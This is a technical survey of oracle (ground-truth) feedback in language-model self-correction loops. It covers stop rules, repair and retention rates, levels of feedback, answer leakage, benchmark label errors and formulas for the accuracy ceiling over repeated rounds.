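# Oracle feedback baselines for language-model self-correction: estimating the ceiling and designing fair ablations

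## How self-correction loops work and why researchers add ground truth

Self-correction aims to improve a large language model's answers without retraining the model. The model drafts an answer, some component judges the draft, and the model can then rewrite it. Researchers have proposed many versions since about 2022, mostly in the hope that models could recognise errors more easily than avoid them. The results conflict, in good part because the component that judged the drafts had access to the correct answer in some experiments but not in others.

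### One problem, from draft to stop

*Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks* (Kim, Baldi and McAleer, 2023) illustrates the loop with a school arithmetic problem. Valerie earns $5,000 a month, half of what her brother earns, and their mother earns twice what the two siblings earn combined. The task is to find how much all three earn together, which is $45,000 ($5,000 for Valerie, $10,000 for her brother and $30,000 for their mother).

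The generator is the model that writes the first draft. In this example, it calculated all three incomes correctly but gave the mother's $30,000 as the total. The validator (called a critic, a verifier or a feedback module in other papers) then accepts or rejects the draft, and this decision is the verdict. If it rejects the draft, it may also send a feedback message, here a comment that the sum should include Valerie, her brother and her mother. The reviser uses the question, the draft and the message to write a new answer, which in this case was $45,000. The reviser is often the same model as the generator, and in this example a single model filled all three roles.

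The loop also needs a stop rule. It can stop when the validator accepts a draft, after a fixed number of rounds, or at whichever comes first. The choice matters because the prompt for revision may assume that the previous answer was rejected. Kim and colleagues' prompt, for example, told the model to review its previous answer and find problems with it. A model given that instruction after a correct answer may report problems anyway.

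*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) includes an example of a model replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. The question is how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 first gave the correct answer, $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it calculated that four yogurts last two days and kept the correct daily cost of $2.50, but then multiplied by 15 instead of 30 and got $37.50.

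Two rates describe what a round of revision does to a whole test set. The repair rate is the share of wrong answers that become correct, as Valerie's did. The retention rate is the share of correct answers that stay correct, which the answer to Terry's yogurt problem did not.

### Where the verdict comes from

A validator can rely only on the model's own judgement, which Huang and colleagues named intrinsic self-correction. It can also use tools or documents that would be available in deployment, such as an interpreter that runs the generated code or a search engine that looks up a claim. A validator with access to the ground truth, meaning the benchmark's answer key, is called an oracle. Researchers use oracles for measurement, because anyone who already has the answers has little reason to ask a model for them.

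In their survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sort experiments by whether the same loop could run in a real application. They call a framework realistic if it could, and unrealistic if it needs information that a real application would not have, such as the answer key.

They then divide the realistic frameworks into fair and unfair ones by the quality of the first draft. A fair experiment starts from the best draft the generator could have produced with the information available to the rest of the loop. Checking a program with a code interpreter is fair, because there is no easy way to use an interpreter before there is code to run. Searching the web only to check an answer is unfair, because the generator could have searched too. An unfair loop may still make a good product, and researchers can compare its final answers with those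 of other methods, but it gives no evidence that revision improves on the best draft the generator could have written.

Kamoi and colleagues list three questions that self-correction papers try to answer: whether models can correct themselves unaided, whether they can do so with outside information, and whether the final answers beat those of other methods. In their view, researchers cannot answer any of these questions with a loop that uses ground truth, and their checklist requires leaving ground truth out for all three.

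### How labels entered the loop

Kim and colleagues tested their method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), on eight reasoning benchmarks with GPT-3.5. They allowed at most two rounds and ended the loop as soon as the answer matched the ground truth. Scores rose on all eight. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy went from 77.95% to 85.43%.

The paper discloses the rule, and its appendix gives the scores without it. Without the rule, the GSM8K score fell to 72.83%, and the score on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, fell from 64.56% to 46.06%. Scores on seven of the eight benchmarks ended below those of a single draft, some only slightly. The main results table gives the opposite impression.

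*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used labels similarly in some of its experiments. An Actor generates and revises answers, an Evaluator judges them, and a Self-Reflection model turns each failure into written advice for the next attempt. On 100 questions from HotpotQA, which asks for facts spread over several Wikipedia articles, the Evaluator checked whether each answer exactly matched the answer key. The Actor retried only the questions it had failed, until it succeeded or failed three times in a row.

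When the Actor was also given the relevant passages, it still missed 39% of the questions at first, and the loop improved accuracy by 14%. Shinn and colleagues describe this as correction without access to the ground-truth answer. The Actor never saw the text of that answer, but each retry revealed that its last answer was wrong, which could be determined only from the answer key. Leakage is information about the correct answer that reaches the reviser through the oracle, and even a bare rejection leaks a little.

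Parts of *Reflexion* do not depend on labels. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, one version of the system reflected whenever the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. That version completed 130 of 134 tasks, and Kamoi and colleagues class the experiment as fair.

### The same loop with and without labels

Huang and colleagues tested self-correction with and without correct labels. With labels, the loop ended when the answer was correct; without them, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. They used the benchmarks on which the earlier papers had reported gains and mostly kept those papers' prompts, which had the model answer, review its answer, and answer again in light of the review. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full sets of 1,319 questions from GSM8K, 1,221 from CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA. To save money, they tested GPT-4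 on random samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets, along with 100 from HotpotQA. Each model had at most two rounds of correction.

| Model and benchmark | First draft (%) | With labels (%) | Without labels, after two rounds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
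| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Every score rises in the column with labels and falls in the column without them. The HotpotQA rows deserve little weight because one percentage point there is a single question. The most striking result is GPT-3.5's on CommonSenseQA, where only 41.8% of the final answers were right, so the model can have kept at most 55% of its correct first answers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which often look somewhat relevant, so that a prompt asking for problems pushes the model towards one of them. In one case GPT-3.5 correctly chose "puncture wound" as the result of a thrust with a sharp sword, then changed its answer to "competition".

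The wording of the prompt explains some of the damage. With a more neutral request to verify the answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a point on GSM8K. It still did not gain. Llama-2, an open model, fell from 62.0% to 41.5% under the same request. (The paper also found that several samples and a majority vote, known as self-consistency, beat a debate between models at equal cost, and that one published gain came from an incomplete initial prompt.)

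### Why accuracy never falls when labels stop the loop

The rise in the labelled column was guaranteed in one respect before anyone ran the experiment. Let *a* be the share of first drafts that are correct, *q* the retention rate and *r* the repair rate. If every draft goes through one round of revision, then

accuracy after the round = *a* × *q* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

A stop rule based on labels ends the loop for every correct draft, so the reviser never changes one and *q* equals 1. The formula becomes *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*. Since *r* cannot be negative, the result cannot be lower than *a*. The score on any single question cannot fall either, however many rounds the loop runs, because replacing one wrong answer with another leaves the score unchanged and the loop stops as soon as a right answer appears. This requires only that the same label stops the loop and grades the final answer. Given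 enough questions, even a reviser that ignored the feedback and guessed would raise the score.

Without labels, the round raises accuracy only if (1 − *a*) × *r* is larger than *a* × (1 − *q*). Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) express the same condition in *The Calibration Floor* using a damage rate, which is 1 − *q*. The condition gets harder to meet as models improve. At GPT-3.5's 75.9% on GSM8K, each percentage point lost from the retention rate cancels about three points of repair rate. At GPT-4's 95.5%, it cancels about 21. Huang and colleagues say that the key to successful self-correction is preventing the model from changing correct answers, and that the labels had been doing this.

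### Models of 2025 and 2026

Those experiments used models from 2023, and newer results weaken the flat claim that models cannot correct themselves. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called CorrectBench and tested a range of correction methods on newer models. Many of the methods helped on average. Using a method that checks an answer through a series of verification questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected 40.8% of its wrong answers on three hard datasets and made 7.5% of its correct ones wrong. RCI did less well across models, gaining half a point on GSM8K and losing 3.7 points on CommonSenseQA.

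The largest gains in CorrectBench need careful interpretation. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, one method added 22 points to an average first-draft score of 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so blind guessing should score about 25%. An average below that suggests that something other than weak reasoning lowered the first-draft scores.

Formatting is one possible reason that accuracy changes after revision. A grading script marks an answer wrong if it cannot find it in the text, and revision gives the model another chance to put the answer where the script can find it. Chen and colleagues separated this effect from real changes of answer. In their five tests on two very large recent models, revision changed accuracy by as much as 27.5 points, and none of the net change came from cases where the script could read both answers. These tests were small, but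 an oracle loop can have the same problem. If the oracle rejects a draft because its answer is unreadable, a readable rewrite counts as a correction even if the answer is the same.

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) examines when newer models can correct themselves without labels. It tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found the most consistent gains on SAT problems, which ask for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved from 75.6% to 93.6% and did not change any correct answers to wrong ones. It checked its own answers well enough that an oracle protecting the correct ones from revision would have added nothing.

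On the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of the questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its score fell from 35.0% to 34.5%. If a label had ended the loop whenever a draft was correct, the same corrections would have raised the score to 47.75%. The gap between self-correction with and without labels, which Huang and colleagues showed in 2023, persists on tasks like this one.

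Reasoning models work through a long chain of thought before they answer, which leaves less for an outer loop to correct, and Tie and colleagues found only marginal gains for them. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) offers a partial explanation. Tsui planted the same error either in a model's own answer or in the user's message. Fourteen models without reasoning training corrected the error far more often when it was in the user's message, with an average gap of 64.5%. Reasoning models showed little or no gap, which fits the idea that they fix many errors before finishing the first draft. Because the errors were planted, the 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models miss errors they make themselves.

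### What an oracle is for

Researchers run loops with ground truth because the cause of a failed loop is otherwise unclear. The validator may have missed the errors, or the reviser may have been unable to fix the ones it was told about. An oracle removes the validator's mistakes, so any failure that remains has another cause.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) use an oracle this way in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*. The model writes its reasoning as separate steps. If an oracle reports that the final answer is wrong, the model picks out the first faulty step and resumes from the step before it. The improvement was 15–31% across eight models, though some improvement was bound to appear, for the reasons above. The comparison with the same procedure on ordinary running text is more informative because both versions had the same oracle, and the stepwise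 version corrected more answers. Samanta and colleagues report the loop without an oracle as a separate experiment, and claim more modestly that it matches or beats other self-correction methods.

An oracle can show where improvement is possible. The usual measure is headroom, the score with an oracle minus the score without correction, under stated conditions. GPT-3.5 had 13.9 points of headroom on CommonSenseQA, so better verdicts could be worth having on that task. This does not show that the deployed loop improves answers. When GPT-3.5 used its own judgement instead of the labels, as it would have to in deployment, its score fell by 34 points.

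## Deciding what the oracle knows and what it may say

Papers that report a gain "with an oracle" can describe quite different experiments. Kim and colleagues used the answer key only to end the loop when the answer was right. In other experiments, a strong model reads a full worked solution and writes the reviser an explanation of its mistake. Designing an oracle therefore means choosing what information it has and how much of that information reaches the reviser.

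### What the oracle has access to

An oracle may have only the final answer, a full worked solution, or, for programming tasks, tests hidden from the generator. Access alone does not determine the message, since an oracle with the full solution can still send only the word "wrong". When a language model writes the feedback, extra access may not improve it much.

*What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), by Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues, varied how much the feedback provider knew about the correct answer. A teacher model commented on each wrong answer, with instructions not to reveal the right one, and a student model had up to ten attempts. Four Gemma 4 models filled both roles in every combination. On Linguini, a set of puzzles about unfamiliar rules, students solved 19.5% of the problems when the teacher had no privileged information and 46.3% when it had the final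 answer. On ARC-AGI1, a set of grid puzzles, the share rose only from 36.2% to 40.8%. On olympiad mathematics, giving the teacher the full solution helped no more than giving it the final answer. Accuracy there, averaged over the ten attempts, was 42.8% with no privileged information, 47.5% with the final answer and 47.1% with the full solution.

One likely reason is that models are poor at comparing a draft with a solution. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the faulty step in a student's work even when given the reference solution. An oracle that writes explanations therefore gives a reliable verdict, taken from the answer key, and less reliable explanations, written by a model. A paper that uses such an oracle should report how often the explanations were correct.

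An oracle that has only the final answer also misses faults behind a correct result. *ORSMT* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2026) studied models that turn a planning problem into written mathematics and then into solver code. Of 4,931 outputs with the correct answer, 343 had no proven match between the mathematics and the code, and this oracle would have accepted all 343.

### Seven levels of feedback

The table below orders oracle feedback by how much it usually reveals. The messages respond to the draft that wrongly gave the mother's $30,000 as the family's total income in Valerie's problem.

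| Level | Message to the reviser | Question the level answers |
|---|---|---|
| Silent stopping | None beyond the usual request to revise | How much do extra attempts add when correct drafts are safe? |
| "Wrong" | "Your answer is wrong." | Does it help the reviser to know that the draft failed? |
| Error location | "The first error is in the last step." | Can the reviser repair an error once something else has found it? |
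| Explanation, answer withheld | "The question asks what all three earn, and you gave one person's income." | Can the reviser act on a correct diagnosis? |
| Complete list of violations | "The total omits Valerie. The total omits her brother." | Can the reviser fix everything when no error goes unreported? |
| Valid alternatives | "The last step could be 5,000 + 10,000 + 30,000, or 15,000 + 30,000." | Can the reviser choose a valid step and carry it out? |
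| The answer | "The answer is $45,000." | Can the reviser return a known answer in a form the grader accepts? |

Silent stopping requires a revision prompt that doesn't reveal that the last answer was wrong. Otherwise, the experiment belongs one row down. At the other extreme, giving the reviser the correct answer is a useful control. Any score below 100% there points to formatting problems, a faulty grading script or a reviser that keeps its draft answer, and the same problems will lower the score at every other level.

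The order depends on the task. On a true-or-false question, telling the model it is wrong already gives it the answer. A list of violations can also be less complete than it looks, for example if the program that compiles it stops after the first few.

### Giving the model the location of its error

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known test of error location. Its dataset contains 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, with the first logical error in each labelled. People labelled the solutions for four kinds of puzzle and agreed almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, found the right location only 52.9% of the time.

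Tyen and colleagues then measured correction separately by supplying the location of the error. A program deleted the faulty step and everything after it. It then had PaLM 2 rewrite the step, with some randomness, until the step changed or the model had made eight attempts. The model then completed the solution. It received no message about its error at any point. As a control, the program repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen location.

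| Task | Wrong answers repaired: true location (%) | Wrong answers repaired: random location (%) | Correct answers lost: true location (%) | Correct answers lost: random location (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5 | 11.8 | 11.1 | 15.6 |
| Tracking shuffled objects | 43.9 | 20.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Logical deduction | 36.9 | 21.6 | 11.4 | 13.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0 | 10.6 | 0.0 | 8.9 |
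| Matching brackets | 18.1 | 5.2 | 6.8 | 15.9 |

On every task, the model repaired more answers when given the true error location than when given a random one. The random location still produced between 29% and 59% of those repairs, so a good part of the gain came from writing the solution again. Without that control, the whole gain would have seemed to come from knowing where the error was.

The oracle's feedback also made some correct answers wrong, which can never happen with a stop rule based on final answers. The oracle checked the reasoning rather than the final answer used for grading, and a solution can contain a logical error and still end correctly. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the shuffled-objects task, the procedure would raise an original accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%.

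### Adding valid alternatives

A validator that can find an error may also be able to list acceptable alternatives. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), Ray and Goyal used a test system called VeriHarness to measure what each part of such feedback contributes. They generated 50 text adventures in TextWorld, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step goal. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the game engine ran it from the start. If the plan did not win, the model received feedback and tried again, up to a total of four calls per game.

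In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the second command failed. Ray and Goyal compared four ways of reporting such a failure:

- The raw error gave only the engine's own message, "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state."
- The location and observed value identified the failed command and repeated its text, "open chest".
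- The full information in prose added up to 12 commands that the game would have accepted at that point, such as "take spork from type 4 chest".
- The full information in a keyed record put the same content into labelled JSON fields.

Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, two fairly small open models, each played all 50 games under every policy.

| Feedback | Qwen: won on first call | Qwen: won within four calls | Llama: won on first call | Llama: won within four calls |
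|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw error | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location and observed value | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Full information, prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| Full information, keyed record | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

The alternatives account for nearly all of the improvement. The keyed record beat the raw error by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% interval 28 to 60) and by 42 for Llama (28 to 56). Prose feedback did almost as well as the keyed record, so the labelled fields hardly affected success.

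Qwen's total was 18 wins with the location and observed value and 14 with the raw error, but three of the four extra wins came on the first call, before any feedback. The first prompt named the policy, which may have caused small differences. After the first call, Qwen gained seven wins with the location and six with the raw error, while Llama gained one and two, respectively. The engine counts commands from zero, so "Command 1" means the second command and could have misled the models. Repeating the command's text removed that ambiguity but did not help.

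The ordering was the same when Qwen sampled its answers with some randomness. Over three attempts at each of 20 games, it won 17 of 60 with the raw error, 41 with prose and 44 with the record. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four calls to eight added no wins for either model with the raw error.

Telling the model where its error was helped in Tyen and colleagues' experiment but did almost nothing in Ray and Goyal's. In the first, a program deleted the bad step and forced a new one, whereas Ray and Goyal's models had to interpret a message and rewrite the plan. PaLM 2 could also probably sort words once it was past the mistake, but a model that does not know which commands a game accepts learns little from being told which one failed.

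### Diagnosis or partial answer?

There is a good case for treating the list of commands as diagnosis. The engine computes which commands the rules permit at that moment, without using the winning plan. A deployed agent could receive the same list, so the loop is realistic in Kamoi and colleagues' sense.

But if a plan is on course until the command that fails, the game must accept the next winning command at that point, so the list will contain it unless the limit of 12 cuts it off. The model then has to pick from a dozen options instead of composing a command itself, and when the goal is only two steps long, one good pick may finish the game. In the spork game, the revised plan won by ending with "take spork from type 4 chest", a command from the list. Ray and Goyal did not run two conditions that would show how much this matters. One would remove the winning command from the list, and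 the other would supply a list of permitted commands before the first draft.

The most practical test is where the alternatives come from. A compiler, a game engine or a database schema can list valid options without knowing the answer, so a paper can fairly present the result as the effect of a better validator. Alternatives taken from the answer key reveal part of the answer. In *In-Place Feedback*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a program to send messages about up to four cells of a logic puzzle per turn. Each message, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice", gave away the content of a cell. They also tested a weaker version that said only that the name was not Alice, which is much closer to a diagnosis.

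### How answers leak

Leakage can start in the code that builds the prompt. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an agent that checks values in technical datasheets. A late code review found that the program had been copying the whole record for each question into the agent's prompt, including the correct value and the margin of error that the grader allowed. People had also paraphrased many of the answers in a free-text description field. The team changed the program to send only a short list of permitted fields and added 12 automatic tests to enforce this. Such a list stops accidental copying of other fields, but it does not remove answers written into a permitted field, so the team had to rewrite the descriptions by hand.

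Messages written by a model need a different safeguard, usually masking, in which a program searches each message for the answer and blanks it out. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested feedback ranging from a bare verdict to a stronger model's explanation. It masked the complete final answer but left intermediate steps in place. This keeps the message readable, but intermediate values can still give the answer away. For example, "Add the siblings' $15,000 to the mother's $30,000" never mentions $45,000 but leaves only a sum to do. Masking can also remove harmless text, such as a reference to step 2 when the answer is 2.

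In a leakage audit, a second model reads each message and judges whether it reveals the answer. The result depends on how the audit defines a leak. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) instructs its judge to count a stated answer or an equivalent expression as a leak and explicitly exempts partial set-ups, so the judge would pass the sentence about the $15,000.

Cupiał and colleagues defined a leak more broadly, as information that "trivially helped" the student, and found leaks in at most 5% of messages. But a student with ten attempts can receive nine messages about one problem. If each message had an independent 5% chance of leaking, 37% of the problems that used all nine would include at least one leak. An audit should therefore report the leak rate per problem as well as per message.

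Another check is to give a separate model the question and the feedback, but not the draft, and compare its score with its score on the question alone. A large rise shows that the feedback contains much of the solution, including in paraphrases and intermediate values that a text search would miss. It does not prove that the feedback revealed more than allowed, because a legitimate hint also helps the model answer. A weak model may also fail to use a leak that the reviser could use. Giving the model only the feedback, without the question, is a stricter test that catches little except direct disclosure.

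Giving the writer of the message less information also helps reduce leakage, but it makes the explanation less informed. In *Conversational Task Disambiguation over Tabular Data* (2026), a model asks an oracle to clarify ambiguous database requests. When the model that worded the oracle's replies could also read the full reference query, one measure of leakage rose by up to 10.4 points, although it did not detectably change on one dataset.

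None of these measures stops leakage through the verdict itself. On a question with four options, a reviser that has had three different answers rejected can infer the correct one by elimination. Jiang and colleagues considered this risk and found that their models often stuck to one or two options even after being told those options were wrong. A reviser that keeps better track of its rejected answers could gain more. Fewer rounds reduce the problem, as do questions without answer options, which Choi and colleagues used for two of their benchmarks.

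If some leakage remains, the results should be reported with and without the affected cases. *Investigating Learner-Aware Design of LLM-Generated Educational Feedback* (2026) did this for learners revising their answers. The main conclusion held when leaking feedback was excluded, but two of the five differences it lists were no longer statistically significant. Excluding cases can also bias the results, because messages may leak more often on some kinds of question than on others.

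### Checking the ground truth

So far, we have assumed that the answer key is right. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) found label errors in fifteen benchmarks. In one arithmetic problem, Allan brings 5 balloons to the park and Jake brings 6, then Jake buys 3 more there. The question is how many Jake brought, and the answer in the key is 9. An ordinary test would only mark the correct answer, 6, as wrong, but an oracle loop would also ask the model to revise it and count a change to 9 as a successful repair.

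Bad labels are also concentrated among the rejected drafts, which are the only ones the loop revises. If 3% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, and a model truly answers 95% of the questions correctly but never matches a wrong label, the oracle rejects 7.85% of the drafts. More than a third of those rejected drafts are correct. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) shows a similar concentration in image recognition. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult pictures, 42% to 48% of the errors by the five most accurate models were on images with suspect labels.

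Error rates in recent audits are often far above 3%. *SALUS* (2026) reports that a manual review of 200 random tasks from BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries, found 68 (34%) to be faulty. An official update in November 2025 left 47 of them unchanged.

Programming benchmarks also contain flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 after a second audit. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. Closer review with AI agents confirmed 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while experienced engineers counted 249 (34.1%).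 Neither review covered the tasks that had passed the filter, so the true rate could be higher.

Many of these tests reject valid solutions. One imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a working program that gives the function another name fails. In an oracle loop, the error message would give the reviser the required name. The score would rise because the feedback supplied a detail missing from the task description, but the gain would look like self-correction.

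Tests can also accept incorrect programs. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an auditor model wrote extra tests for programs that had passed every hidden test in SWE-bench Verified. It overturned 26.8% of those passes, using only tests that the program failed and the reference solution passed. But a program can differ from the reference and still be correct, so stricter tests can end up rejecting correct programs. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an effort to strengthen the same benchmark in which 53 of the 500 tasks received new tests tied to details of the reference solution. The team had to revise or remove them.

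Feedback cannot compensate for a test that misses the error. Ray and Goyal ran Qwen on 15 programming tasks with one visible test each. All 15 first drafts passed, so the loop stopped there, but one program then failed the hidden tests.

Checking every label by hand is expensive, but models can help find the suspicious ones. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this using the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions. On a sound question, stronger models match the answer key more often. If they match it less often than weaker models, the key is probably wrong. GPT-5.4, weighing the opinions of other strong models, judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions to be mislabelled, though these models may share mistakes. Some of the other flagged questions had no single best answer, so correcting the key can't fix them.

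A small study can use a simpler version. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports hand-checking every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly and finding two wrong answer keys in a high-school statistics exam. Both methods miss a wrong key when the models give the same wrong answer. Questions that remain in dispute should go into a separate set, as in *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. Researchers should choose these questions before they run the loop, so that the results cannot influence the choice.

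### A specification to print

A paper can describe its oracle in half a page. The entries below describe the oracle for an imaginary study of grade-school math problems. This oracle explains errors but withholds the answer.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Ground truth | Final answers from a named release of the benchmark; the appendix lists corrected and disputed questions, with separate scores for the disputed ones |
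| Access | The verdict uses the final answer; the model that writes the message also reads the worked solution |
| Matching rule | Numbers must be equal after removal of units and commas; an unreadable answer triggers a request to reformat, which does not count as a repair |
| Message | An explanation of the first error only; the appendix prints the full prompt and ten random messages |
| Forbidden content | The final answer, equivalent expressions, and correct intermediate values that are absent from the draft |
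| Reviser's view | The question, all earlier drafts and all earlier messages |
| Stop rule | The first correct answer or three revisions, whichever comes first |
| Message accuracy | Share of 100 random explanations that two people judged correct |
| Leakage | Rate per message and per question, the fresh reader's score with and without the messages, and the main result without the leaking cases |
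| Deployable parts | None; both the verdict and the explanation depend on the key |

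## Calculating how much a perfect validator could add

Most oracle experiments stop after two or three rounds, and no real validator is perfect. Basic probability helps estimate what further rounds would add and how much of the gain would remain if the validator made mistakes.

### Accuracy over several rounds

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, apply the formula for a single round of revision to every round, each time starting from the accuracy that the previous round produced. If Acc₀ is the accuracy of the first drafts, Accₜ is the accuracy after *t* rounds, and *q* and *r* are again the retention and repair rates, then

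Accₜ = Accₜ₋₁ × *q* + (1 − Accₜ₋₁) × *r*

Accuracy stops changing once each round breaks as many correct answers as it repairs wrong ones. Call that level *L*. Putting *L* on both sides of the formula and solving gives

*L* = *r* / (1 − *q* + *r*)

Subtracting *L* from both sides of the recursion shows how quickly accuracy gets there. Each round multiplies the distance from *L* by *q* − *r*, so

Accₜ = *L* − (*q* − *r*)ᵗ × (*L* − Acc₀)

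*L* does not depend on the starting accuracy. Suppose a model starts at 76% accuracy and corrects 19% of its wrong answers each round. Its accuracy will rise towards 90.5% if it keeps 98% of its correct answers each round, stay at 76% if it keeps 94%, and fall towards 65.5% if it keeps 90%.

An oracle that stops the loop at every correct answer makes *q* equal to 1. *L* is then also 1, and the formula becomes

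Accₜ = 1 − (1 − *r*)ᵗ × (1 − Acc₀)

In each round, a fraction 1 − *r* of the wrong answers stays wrong. However small *r* is, the formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%.

Yang and colleagues tested the recursion on eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3-8B, and eight datasets, including GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. They ran only some of the 64 combinations. For each one they ran, they estimated the two rates from a single round, then compared the predicted curve with five real rounds of revision without outside feedback. The predicted and measured curves were close, though the team judged the fit from plots. They also artificially set Llama-3-8B's initial accuracy to values between 0% and 100%, and its accuracy converged to the same level every time.

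Constant rates are more likely in this set-up because the reviser received only its latest answer and could not use earlier attempts. Many oracle loops instead give the reviser all of its earlier drafts and the messages about them.

Yang and colleagues also tested the oracle formula and report that accuracy converges to 100%. On tasks with free-form answers, they stopped revising each answer once it was correct. On multiple-choice tasks, they set the retention probability to 1 in their calculations. Convergence to 100% is almost inevitable on the multiple-choice tasks because the method assigns every option at least a tiny probability in every round. Any wrong answer will therefore eventually change to the right one, though this could take thousands of rounds.

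### Why the ceiling may be well below 100%

The oracle formula uses one repair rate for all questions. Suppose instead that a model has two wrong answers, one with a 40% chance of being repaired in each round and one with no chance. The average repair rate is 20%, so the formula predicts that 64% of the errors will remain after two rounds and 11% after ten. The true expected figures are 68% and 50%, because the model almost always repairs the first answer within ten rounds but never repairs the second.

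If question *i* has repair rate *rᵢ*, its chance of still being wrong after *t* rounds is (1 − *rᵢ*)ᵗ. For two or more rounds, this expression is convex in *rᵢ*, so by Jensen's inequality its average over all the questions is at least as large as its value at the average rate. Using the average repair rate therefore understates the remaining errors and overstates later accuracy, unless every question has the same rate.

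GPT-3.5's results on GSM8K show how much the estimated repair rate can depend on whether all errors are equally repairable. In Huang and colleagues' run with labels, accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% in two rounds, so the share of wrong answers fell from 24.1% to 15.7%. If all errors were equally repairable, the share that survived each round was √(15.7 / 24.1), or 0.807, and the repair rate was about 0.19 per round. Kim and colleagues' run on the same benchmark implies almost the same rate. If half of the errors were unfixable, the other half must have had a repair rate of about 0.45 per round to produce the same final score.

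| Rounds | Accuracy if all errors are equally repairable (%) | Accuracy if half of the errors are unfixable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
| 1 | 80.5 | 81.3 |
| 2 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| 3 | 87.3 | 85.9 |
| 5 | 91.7 | 87.3 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 87.9 |

Half is an arbitrary choice. If each question's repair rate stays the same from round to round, the two-round result is consistent with any round-ten accuracy between 84.3% and 97.2%. Accuracy would be 84.3% if the first two rounds had already repaired everything fixable, and 97.2% only if all errors were equally repairable.

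A third round would have narrowed this range considerably. After two rounds, about 207 of the 1,319 answers were still wrong. The expected number of repairs in the next round would be about 40 if all errors were equally repairable, but only about 22 if half of the original errors were unfixable. Papers should report the repair rate separately for each round, as a share of the answers still wrong when the round begins. If that rate falls, the formula with a single rate will overestimate how much a perfect validator could add.

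Yang and colleagues also derive a version of the theory with separate rates for each question. For whole datasets, they treat the average rates as constant, and they show that these averages barely changed between rounds for Llama-3-8B. But they tested this without an oracle, so some correct answers kept turning wrong, which added new and often fixable errors. With an oracle, correct answers stay correct, so the remaining errors become harder to fix on average.

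In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) measured how inaccurate predictions from average rates become when the mix of questions changes. The model Mistral answered computer-generated arithmetic problems at five levels of complexity, then answered each one again after reading a worked solution by Llama 3.2. Reitich estimated the repair and retention rates on two sets of problems and used them to predict accuracy on a third. When the mix of levels stayed the same, predictions from the average rates were off by 0.8 points. When the test contained a single level, they were off by 7.1 points on average, compared with 3.8 points for predictions from rates estimated separately at each level.

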